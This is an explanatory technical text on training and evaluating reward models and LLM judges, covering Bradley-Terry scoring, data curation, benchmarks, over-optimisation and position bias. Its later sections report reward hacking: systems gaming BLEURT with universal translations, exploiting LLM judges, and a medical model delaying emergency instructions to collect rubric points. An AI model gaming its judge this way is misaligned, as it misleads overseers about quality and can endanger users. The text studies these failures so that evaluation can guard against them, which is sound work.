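Suppose a customer's parcel is a week late. Reply A apologises, explains the delay and refunds the delivery charge. Reply B says, "We apologise for any inconvenience." The reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model's probability that a rater prefers A is sigmoid(1.5), or about 0.82. The loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, if the rater preferred A, and −log 0.18, or about 1.70, if the rater preferred B.

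The size of each correction depends on how wrong the model was. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in scores equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice. That probability is 0.18 if the rater preferred A and 0.82 if the rater preferred B, so the second label produces a correction more than four times as large. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it.

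If many raters judge the same pair, the loss is lowest when the model's probability that A is better equals the share of raters who prefer A. If 82 of 100 raters prefer A, that happens when A's score is about 1.5 higher than B's. The difference in scores therefore measures how widely people agree that A is better, not how much better it is. A small improvement that nearly everyone notices and prefers will produce a large difference in scores.

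### Why the retailer can't set a pass mark

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant c to both scores changes nothing:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 therefore fit the late-parcel example as well as 2.0 and 0.5. The constant can also differ for every prompt, so the training pairs don't determine the zero point of each prompt's scale. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes these scores as meaningful only within one prompt. Since one network computes all the scores, they may be roughly comparable across similar prompts, but the loss does not require this.

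This is a serious limitation for a grader. If the retailer passes every reply that scores above 1.0, it may pass a poor reply about parcels and fail a good one about returns. A reply can also score higher than another and still be bad. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, left the reward model out of one test for this reason. The test required a yes-or-no verdict on whether a single answer contained made-up content, and a model trained on preferences doesn't define such a verdict.

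The scores are still useful for comparing answers to the same prompt. The retailer can pick the best of ten drafts, or run two versions of its chatbot on the same 1,000 questions and compare their average scores. Each question's unknown constant is included once in both averages, so it cancels out. The retailer can also set a pass mark by scoring a barely acceptable reply to each question and subtracting that score from those of the other replies to the same question. But someone has to write the barely acceptable replies, which brings back much of the work of writing references.

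Scoring answers one at a time also makes the choice less sensitive to their order. When Nandakishore swapped the order of the answers, the reward model changed its choice on 0.2% of items, compared with 21.9% for a prompted Qwen 3 8B, which read the answers together.

### The data determine what counts as better

A reward model learns whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the others in its training data. If raters tended to choose longer apologies, length alone can raise the score.

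In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two public collections of preference pairs. The collection from the AI company Skywork made the models better at judging safety and spotting answers that miss the question, while the one from Tülu, an open chatbot project, made them better at catching factual errors. Training on both gave a higher average than either alone, for every starting model. The starting model also mattered. At judging mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is itself strong at mathematics, beat ones built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

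Skywork-Reward-V2 is the best evidence that good data can make up for a small model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used the plain Bradley-Terry loss and models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They put most of their effort into the data, 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many with unreliable labels.

In the first stage, human annotators checked pairs under a strict protocol. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have code run before judging it. They could consult AI models but not leave the decision to them. The researchers then tested a reward model on the human-checked pairs and searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those it found difficult. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice, the number of new pairs was:

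k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

The method would add two new pairs for the late-parcel pair, where p = 0.82, and eight for a pair that the model ranked wrongly. Several large language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

The second stage used no human labour. It kept a pair only if the original label matched the choice of a reward model trained solely on human-checked data. The label also had to match the choice of either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models. Altogether, 26 million of the 40 million pairs remained.

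Curating the data was essential. In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the small starting set. In one round of the first stage, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

The information and tools given to annotators also made a large difference. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 points when they had search engines and other tools as well. A retailer training a reward model should therefore give its annotators the returns policy and order records along with the replies they compare.

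The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues report them.

| Judge | Kind | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, built on Llama 3.1 | reward model | 8 billion | 85.8 |
| Skywork-V2, built on Qwen 3 | reward model | 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Skywork-V2, built on Llama 3.2 | reward model | 3 billion | 77.1 |
| Skywork-V2, built on Qwen 3 | reward model | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
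| INF-ORM, the best earlier open model | reward model | 70 billion | 73.8 |
| Skywork-V2, built on Qwen 3 | reward model | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | prompted | not published | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | prompted | not published | 70.4 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than a 70-billion-parameter reward model, about 40 times its size, and beat it on five of the seven benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model also outscored the 70-billion-parameter model after training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of an early version of the data. This is strong evidence that poor data had limited reward models more than small size had. But size still matters, since the Qwen-based models improved steadily from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

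The starting model also matters. The two 8-billion-parameter models used the same training pairs, but their scores differed by 6.5 points. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also trained an experimental version of the Llama-based model on data that included discarded pairs with their labels reversed. It averaged 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels on those pairs were wrong.

### What the benchmarks test

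*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a good answer and a bad one, and the model passes if it scores the good answer higher. The items cover chat, reasoning and safety.

The best models now score above 90% on RewardBench, and the benchmark has become a poor guide to their quality. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that improvements from about 80% to over 90% often brought no gain on newer benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results in the chatbots trained on them. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a chatbot with a reward model.)

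RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, and about 70% are questions from real users that had never been published, so earlier models can't have seen them in training. For most prompts, the judge has to pick the one correct answer out of four, and guessing gets only 25%. The benchmark covers six areas:

- factual accuracy
- precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u"
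- mathematics
- safety, including when to refuse
- focus, meaning whether the answer addresses the question
- ties, where several answers are equally correct

Ties, where several answers are equally correct, are a useful test of a reward model trained on pairs that always had a winner. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer, and the gap in score between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

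*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge can ignore style. In earlier benchmarks, a strong model often wrote the good answer and a weaker model the bad one, so a judge could succeed by recognising the stronger model's style. In *RM-Bench*, GPT-4o usually wrote both answers, with a subtle error in one. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

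Three of those nine comparisons are "easy" because the correct answer is more elaborate, three are "normal" because the styles match, and three are "hard" because the wrong answer is more elaborate. One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about quantum superposition. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave a correct sentence about it a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

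In 2024, a leading reward model got only 46.6% of the hard comparisons right, which is worse than guessing. The training data probably explain much of this. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on an unmodified earlier Skywork data set, and the model scored 87.6% on easy comparisons but 42.4% on hard ones. The Llama-based Skywork-V2 model, which was trained on better data, scored 97.0% and 86.5%. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Skywork-V2 still got only 54.8% of the hard comparisons right, so the smallest models remain easy to mislead with a polished wrong answer.

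### Small reward models beside large prompted judges

Nandakishore's comparison from October 2026 includes an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model and two prompted Qwen 3 models. The last column shows results on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The RewardBench 2 figures leave out the ties.

| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
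|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 8 billion | reward model | 97.6% | 87.6% | 92.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | prompted | 86.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | prompted | 77.8% | 67.5% | 67.6% | 61.1% |
| Random guessing | | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The reward model easily outperformed even a prompted model four times its size. However, the Qwen models could write at most 64 tokens, too few to work through a problem before answering.

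More capable judges do better. The next table shows RewardBench 2 scores by area. The smallest model's figures come from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, and the others from Malik and colleagues.

| Judge | Average | Facts | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama, 8 billion | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
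| Claude Opus 4, prompted | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 4 billion | 75.5 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.2 | 92.2 | 96.6 | 67.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 0.6 billion | 61.3 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 71.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 34.0 |

The best small reward model had the highest average, with its largest leads in focus and safety, but Gemini scored 12 points higher in mathematics. The smallest Skywork model did reasonably well on safety but badly on ties, meaning it often gave equally correct answers very different scores or ranked a wrong answer above a right one.

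Reasoning is the clearest weakness of these reward models. In tests by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, the Llama-based Skywork model averaged 80.0% on JudgeBench, while OpenAI's o3-mini, set to its highest reasoning effort, averaged 86.2%. The reward model was better on knowledge questions (76.6% against 67.5%) but worse on reasoning (75.5% against 89.8%) and code (78.6% against 100%).

Newer judges have widened this gap. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports 93.1% on JudgeBench for GPT-6, while the weaker, Qwen-based Skywork model scores 71.1%. Reward models probably lag because they compute a score in one pass, so they can't solve a logic puzzle first and then check the answers against their solution.

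A retailer grading customer service replies has little need for a reward model that can solve logic puzzles, so it should care more about the results for facts and focus. The retailer may also need its own test. Gehrmann doubts the value of general reward-model benchmarks because what counts as a proper refusal depends on the product and the organisation's policies.

### From picking answers to training on the score

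A benchmark measures how well a reward model ranks a fixed set of answers. In practice, developers often use the reward model's scores to change which answers a system gives. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n answers to each prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest.

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 is a good guide to how well it picks the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of their picks was 0.87.

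The result was different when Malik and colleagues trained chatbots on the scores from 17 reward models, using a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. Some of the highest-scoring ones produced worse chatbots, because they had been built on a different base model from the chatbot or trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

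Reinforcement learning can also optimise a system too heavily for the reward model's scores. The reward model only approximates what people want, so it scores some answers higher than they deserve. Continuing to train the system for higher scores will lead it to produce more of these answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

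### How over-optimisation grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human raters would have had to provide an enormous number of labels, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, in their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and checked how the gold model's score changed.

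They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the system's answers have moved from those it would have given originally. For best-of-n sampling, it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

Picking the best of 16 answers gives a KL of about 1.8, and the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9. With d as the square root of the KL, and the gold score set to 0 at the start, two formulas fitted the results:

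best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the change in the gold score, α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation sets in. In both formulas, R rises to a peak and then falls. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α / (2β).

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, after rising by 1.0. Reaching that point takes about 150 answers per prompt. With 60,000 answers, d is about 3.2 and the improvement has shrunk to 0.66. The proxy's score for the chosen answers has kept rising, so a developer who looked only at that score would think the system was still improving.

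Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. This test makes the formula much more convincing than one fitted to all the data afterwards.

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. In reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for all sizes, so the benefit came from a lower β, which makes the gold score peak later and higher. The size of the language model being trained had little effect on where the peak occurred. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

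More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, so developers can't use the formulas to work out how many labels to buy.

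Random error alone doesn't explain the decline. Suppose that a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected gain in quality is then:

gain in quality = gain in proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality, each extra point on the proxy brings 0.8 points of quality. The benefit is smaller than it looks but never becomes a loss. The gold score fell in the experiments, so the proxies must also have made other errors, such as giving high scores to kinds of answers that were rare or absent in their training data.

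The study's main weakness is that it measures quality with a gold model instead of human judgments. The gold model has the same basic design as the proxies, and people may notice problems that no reward model detects. The models are also old. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern using GPT-4's choices between answers as the measure of quality. It tested methods that train a chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't solve the problem.

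### What systems learn from a flawed judge

Optimising a system against a judge can make its output worse. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation systems to score well on various metrics. For some language pairs, the systems trained on BLEURT began to produce nearly the same sentences whatever the source text. BLEURT gave these sentences high scores even against unrelated reference translations, while scores on other metrics collapsed. COMET, another metric, was more robust, so the choice of judge matters, but BLEURT's good correlation with human ratings on ordinary translations had not revealed the problem.

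*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines question-answering models trained with a language model as the judge. Models that learned to exploit the judge with one particular answer did so only on the training questions, but the problem spread to new questions when a model learned a form of answer that the judge overrated.

The trained models also refused to give some correct answers that they could have given, because the judge had low confidence in answers of that kind. Using a panel of judges didn't help if the judges all had low confidence in the same kind of answer.

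Training a chatbot with a judge that measures only one quality can also make it worse in other ways. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trained chatbots to score well with a safety judge that returns a probability. On Qwen, harmful requests succeeded about a fifth as often as before. But on Llama, all 15 saved versions of the chatbot lost to the original in a test of general helpfulness. The judge may have measured safety well in both cases, but its score didn't reward anything else. Adding a reward for helpfulness fixed the loss of helpfulness on Llama but not on Qwen.

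### Whether large judges are safer targets

The best evidence in favour of size comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that larger reward models allowed more optimisation before answer quality fell. But their proxy reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, and quality still peaked and then fell with the largest. It is less certain whether the trend continues for a large prompted judge, which learned to judge in a different way.

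Judges that write text can also be exploited. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model with a judge that compared each answer with a fixed one, using a rubric of nine qualities. In the first version of the training recipe, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited the judge. With the final version, quality improved throughout training, but the developers still had to subtract a penalty for length because the judge was biased towards longer answers.

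A detailed rubric isn't a complete defence either. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a medical model trained on rubric scores. Judges that used rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges without rubrics rated its answers lower for factual accuracy. In another study of medical consultations, the reward was the sum of points for separate rubric items. The model learned to delay the most urgent instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice.

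Knowing how the judge works makes it easier to exploit. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) altered a system that answers questions from retrieved documents so that it would score higher with a prompted language-model judge. The system reached nearly perfect scores when it was given or could predict parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompt or the list of facts that a good answer should contain.

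A large judge's main advantage is that it knows more and reasons better. But *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* indicates that the trained model can pick up the judge's blind spots without gaining its knowledge. A more capable judge should still make fewer errors for the model to exploit, so on difficult material a large judge is probably somewhat safer to train against than a small one, though the evidence doesn't support treating it as safe.

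A retailer that never trains a model faces the same risk. If it tries 50 prompts for its chatbot and keeps the one with the highest average score, it is also selecting for the judge's errors, although 50 attempts select for them far less strongly than reinforcement learning does. It should therefore check the winning prompt with human ratings or a different kind of judge, on questions it didn't use to choose the prompt.

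## Judges that choose between two answers

A pairwise judge learns from the same kind of labelled pairs as a reward model. But a reward model reads one answer at a time, so any comparison happens afterwards, between two numbers. A pairwise judge reads the prompt and both answers together and returns a choice. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write this as:

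(Q, R1, R2) → (C, V)

Q is the question, R1 and R2 are the two responses, C is an optional explanation and V is the verdict.

Suppose two replies about a late parcel are identical, except that one promises a refund "within 5 days" and the other "within 5 weeks". A reward model scores each reply separately, so it has to give clearly different scores to two nearly identical texts without comparing them. A pairwise judge can compare the two phrases directly, but it doesn't give either reply a fixed score, so the retailer can't tell from its choice whether the better reply is good enough to send.

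### PairRM

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, built a pairwise judge called PairRanker to pick the best of several chatbots' answers. They argued that answers from good chatbots often differ too subtly for separate scores to capture. PairRanker starts from DeBERTa, an encoder with 400 million parameters. Its input is a single sequence containing the prompt and both answers, with a marker in front of each. The encoder converts each marker into a vector, and a small network uses these vectors to compute a score for each answer. The judge's confidence that answer i is better than answer j is the difference:

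s_ij = s_i − s_j

The scores apply only to that pair. The same answer can get a different score next to another rival.

Jiang and colleagues labelled the training pairs without human judges. They collected answers from 11 open chatbots to 100,000 prompts, measured how similar each answer was to a reference answer using a metric called BARTScore, and counted the more similar answer in each pair as the better one. On 5,000 other prompts, they had ChatGPT compare every pair of answers and rank all 11. PairRanker's picks had an average rank of 3.20, compared with 3.90 for the best single chatbot. PairRanker's scores also correlated more strongly with ChatGPT's ranking than BARTScore's did (0.47 against 0.38), even though only BARTScore used the reference answers.

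The downloadable version, PairRM, was trained on six preference datasets instead. The LLM-Blender project's model card describes them all as human preferences, but GPT-4 supplied the labels in at least one, UltraFeedback. PairRM agreed with human judgments of MT-Bench answers 59.0% of the time, compared with 63.9% for GPT-4, 56.0% for a 13-billion-parameter reward model called UltraRM, and 34.3% for random guessing. This is a strong result for such a small model, though the GPT-4 version in the comparison dates from June 2023. PairRM also reads at most 412 tokens of each answer, which is too few to cover many replies from current chatbots.

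### PandaLM and JudgeLM

PandaLM (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned to write "1", "2" or "Tie", followed by a short reason and its own reference answer. GPT-3.5 supplied 300,000 training examples by comparing answers from five open models of about 7 billion parameters each. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to judge each pair of answers in both orders and discarded pairs whose verdicts conflicted.

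Wang and colleagues tested PandaLM on 999 pairs with human labels. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 59.3% of the time, the 70-billion-parameter version 66.9%, GPT-3.5 63.0% and GPT-4 66.5%. Always choosing the second answer would have scored 47.2%, so the small version had learned something useful. But it did worse than its teacher, and only a version ten times larger matched GPT-4. The test was also easier than ordinary use, because the researchers had removed about 1,500 pairs, mainly ones on which the human raters disagreed.

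A version of PandaLM trained to give only the verdict scored 47.2%, exactly what it would score by always choosing the second answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to write reasons and references helps a great deal, but the verdict-only version may have failed to train properly.

A practical task gives better evidence of PandaLM's usefulness. Wang and colleagues used the small version to choose among 80 training configurations for each of five language models. On 170 prompts, human raters then compared the resulting models with ones trained with standard settings. On average, they preferred the model with PandaLM's settings on 79.8 prompts and the standard one on 25.2, with ties on the rest. A judge that is often wrong about single pairs can still find the better system, because much of its error cancels out over many prompts.

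In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained judges of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers. GPT-4 provided the scores and reasons for training, at a cost of about $4,000. JudgeLM writes a score for each answer, and the higher score wins. It can then add its reasons, but a user can stop it after the scores. Stopping early cut the time the smallest version took to judge 5,000 pairs on one GPU from 6 hours 40 minutes to 24 minutes. With eight GPUs, it took 3 minutes.

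Without reference answers, the smallest JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 on 81.1% of test pairs and the largest on 89.0%, compared with 73.8% for a prompted GPT-3.5. Zhu and colleagues note that their best result, just over 90%, exceeds the 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench. This comparison is misleading because the first figure measures agreement with JudgeLM's own teacher, while the second measures agreement between humans on a different set of answers. Against the human labels in PandaLM's test set, the largest JudgeLM scored 75.2%. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, found that fine-tuned judges can beat GPT-4 on data like their training data but generalise less well.

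### Pairwise judges since 2023

PairRM, PandaLM and JudgeLM all date from 2023, and their starting models and teachers are now far behind the best available. Training methods have changed too. PandaLM and JudgeLM learned by imitating a teacher's judgments. As Singh and colleagues describe, later developers also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes a correct and an incorrect judgment of the same pair and makes the correct one more likely. More recent judges use reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes its own reasoning and earns a reward if its final verdict is right. The training data therefore need only the correct verdict, not a teacher's explanation. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges trained this way, JudgeLRM, CompassJudger2 and Think-J, with its own 14-billion-parameter judge.

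### Turning choices into a ranking

Even with better training, the main drawback of pairwise judging is the number of comparisons. N answers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 answers need 45 comparisons and 20 answers need 190. Judging each pair in both orders doubles that to 380, while a scoring model needs only 20 calls for the same 20 answers. Each pairwise prompt is also longer because it contains two answers.

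A judge's choices can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The judge therefore has to compare A with C even when A has beaten B and B has beaten C. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) gives this as the reason that sorting N answers takes a number of comparisons proportional to N², instead of the much smaller N log N that would be enough if the choices always fitted a single ranking.

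Suppose the retailer compares three versions of its chatbot on 100 questions. The judge prefers A to B on 60 questions, B to C on 70, and C to A on 55. If the retailer saves money by comparing everything with one fixed baseline, the ranking depends entirely on which baseline it chooses:

| Baseline | Win rates against the baseline | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 55%, B 40% | C, A, B |
| B | A 60%, C 30% | A, B, C |
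| C | B 70%, A 45% | B, C, A |

Counting wins ranks B first with 110, then A with 105 and C with 85. Win counts are fair here because every version faced the same opponents equally often. When that isn't the case, the retailer can fit the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models, by finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. This gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. Here the fitted scores are 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for C, which gives the same ranking. The circularity shows up as errors in the fit, which predicts that A should beat B on 48 questions instead of 60 and is also wrong by about 12 for each of the other two pairs.

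*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's choices among three chatbots' answers were inconsistent with any ranking. It used AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by their win rate against one fixed model. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the choices were inconsistent on 4% of questions when the chatbots differed greatly in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5, the rate was 21 to 23% regardless of the difference in quality. Flipping a coin for each comparison would give 25%, so GPT-3.5 was only slightly more consistent than chance.

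The circles disappeared when the results were averaged over all the questions, but the ranking still depended on the baseline. Xu and colleagues then compared all 20 chatbots with one another and fitted Bradley-Terry scores. The Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on public votes, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. This means about 13 of the 190 pairs of chatbots were in the wrong order instead of 17. The gain was modest and required roughly ten times as many comparisons.

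Xu and colleagues also tested a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because it matches each new chatbot with opponents close to its estimated strength. A chatbot joining a leaderboard of 20 is then compared with about 5 others instead of 19, and the ranking is nearly the same. To find only the best of ten answers, Jiang and colleagues suggest keeping the winner of each comparison and testing it against the next answer, which takes nine comparisons. If the judge's choices are circular, however, the winner can depend on the order of the answers. *ELSPR* (2025) removes circular preferences from the judge's training data to try to prevent such choices.

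### Position bias and consistent accuracy

Some judges have position bias, meaning they tend to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Researchers measure it by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting how often it chooses the same position instead of the same answer.

The bias can be severe. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of them for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen 3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Larger judges show the bias too. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries, with no ties allowed. They chose the same position in both orders on between 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1), compared with the 50% expected from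 random choice. Some of this may come from pairs that are similar in quality, since *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes position bias as strongest for such pairs.

The direction of the bias also varies between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined pairs of summaries on which the order affected the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs and favoured the second position on 87% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142, and favoured the second position on 48% and the first on 27%. JudgeLM leans towards the first position. A user therefore has to measure the bias of the particular judge, and can't assume that specialised training has removed it. SpeechJudge, a fine-tuned specialist, had the largest position bias of the models tested in *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), which uses pairs of speech recordings. Its accuracy differed by 29.4 percentage points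 depending on which position held the better recording. However, SpeechJudge was trained mainly to rate how natural speech sounds, and this benchmark covers other qualities.

Consistency alone isn't enough, because a judge can choose the wrong answer in both orders. Consistent accuracy gives credit only if the verdict is right both times. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, a judge is right both ways on 60, wrong both ways on 10, and changes its choice on the other 30. Each of those 30 pairs is right in one order and wrong in the other, so for a choice without ties:

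average accuracy = consistent accuracy + (share of changed choices) / 2

The average accuracy is 75%, but the consistent accuracy is 60%. Random guessing gets 50% on the first measure and 25% on the second. The choice of measure can change how good a judge looks. Qian and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B got 63.1% on JudgeBench when scored the ordinary way, but 46.9% for consistent accuracy.

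Many users run both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, as Wang and colleagues did with PandaLM. This doubles the cost and gives the retailer no answer when the verdicts conflict. Averaging the two results keeps more information but understates real differences in quality. Suppose reply A is better than reply B by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the judge adds 2 to whichever reply comes first. The judge chooses A 95% of the time when A comes first (sigmoid(3)) and 27% of the time when A comes second (sigmoid(−1)). The average is 61%, which corresponds to a difference of 0.45 rather than 1.

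*OSCAR* (2026) found this effect in real judges. Averaging both orders gave an estimate of Llama 4 Scout's sensitivity to quality that was 54% of the estimate from a statistical model that included position. OSCAR therefore fits a separate position term for each judge along with the Bradley-Terry scores. Averaging is usually good enough for a retailer that only wants to know which of two chatbots is better, because this shrinkage doesn't change which one scores higher.

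### Training a judge to ignore the order

The simplest fix during training is to show the model both orders. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the two answers in each of PairRanker's training pairs. Zhu and colleagues added a swapped copy of each example to JudgeLM's training data, with the scores swapped to match. The table shows the effects of this, more data and a larger model. Consistency is the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders.

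| JudgeLM version | Original training pairs | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3,500 | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion, with swapped copies | 3,500 | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| 7 billion | 100,000 | 83.7% | 82.6% |
| 33 billion | 3,500 | 85.4% | 85.2% |
| 33 billion | 100,000 | 90.1% | 87.9% |
| 33 billion, final version | 100,000 | 89.0% | 91.4% |

Swapped copies raised consistency by 5.4 points and needed no extra labelling, so there is little reason to leave them out. Using more data or a larger model raised consistency more than swapping did, and raised agreement with GPT-4 far more. The final version combines swapped copies with training on examples both with and without references. It was more consistent than GPT-4, at 85.8%, but agreed with GPT-4 slightly less often than the plain version did.

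Writing the reasons before the scores also narrowed the gap between the smallest JudgeLM's bias towards the first position and its bias towards the second, from 13.1 to 4.5 points. But consistency rose by less than a point, so most of the order effects remained and were split more evenly between the two positions. Some newer judges are trained for consistency more directly, with reinforcement learning that rewards verdicts for being correct and for staying the same in both orders.

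### When to compare and when to score

Jiang and colleagues tested several trained judges on the same prompts and answers. PairRanker, which compares two answers at a time, had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with ChatGPT's ranking, while SummaReranker and SimCLS, which score each answer separately, reached 0.41 and 0.40. The average rank of the answers they picked was 3.20 for PairRanker, 3.66 for SummaReranker and 3.50 for SimCLS. These results favour comparing answers directly, but the judges also had different training objectives. ChatGPT's ranking also came from pairwise comparisons, which may have favoured PairRanker.

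*The Comparative Trap* (2024), by contrast, concludes that direct comparison amplifies a judge's biases. The study tested five general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, on adversarial pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer often looks more polished. Each model judged the same pairs in two ways, by choosing between the answers directly and by scoring them separately, with the higher score winning. However, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes that judges that score answers separately are easier to fool with answers designed to get a high score.

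Separate scoring and direct comparison can also rank the same answers differently. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that a judge may give one answer 5 and another 4, then prefer the second when comparing them directly. Separate scores can't produce circular choices, though, because numbers always have an order.

The retailer's purpose will often determine which kind of judge it needs. If it wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot is better than the current one, a pairwise judge run in both orders is a good choice, because there are only two candidates and their answers may be very similar. If it wants to find the bad replies among 100,000, it needs a pointwise judge. A pairwise judge would always pick a winner between two bad replies unless it could call a tie, and even a tie wouldn't show that both were bad. Scoring also suits long lists of candidates, because the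 number of pairs grows much faster than the list.

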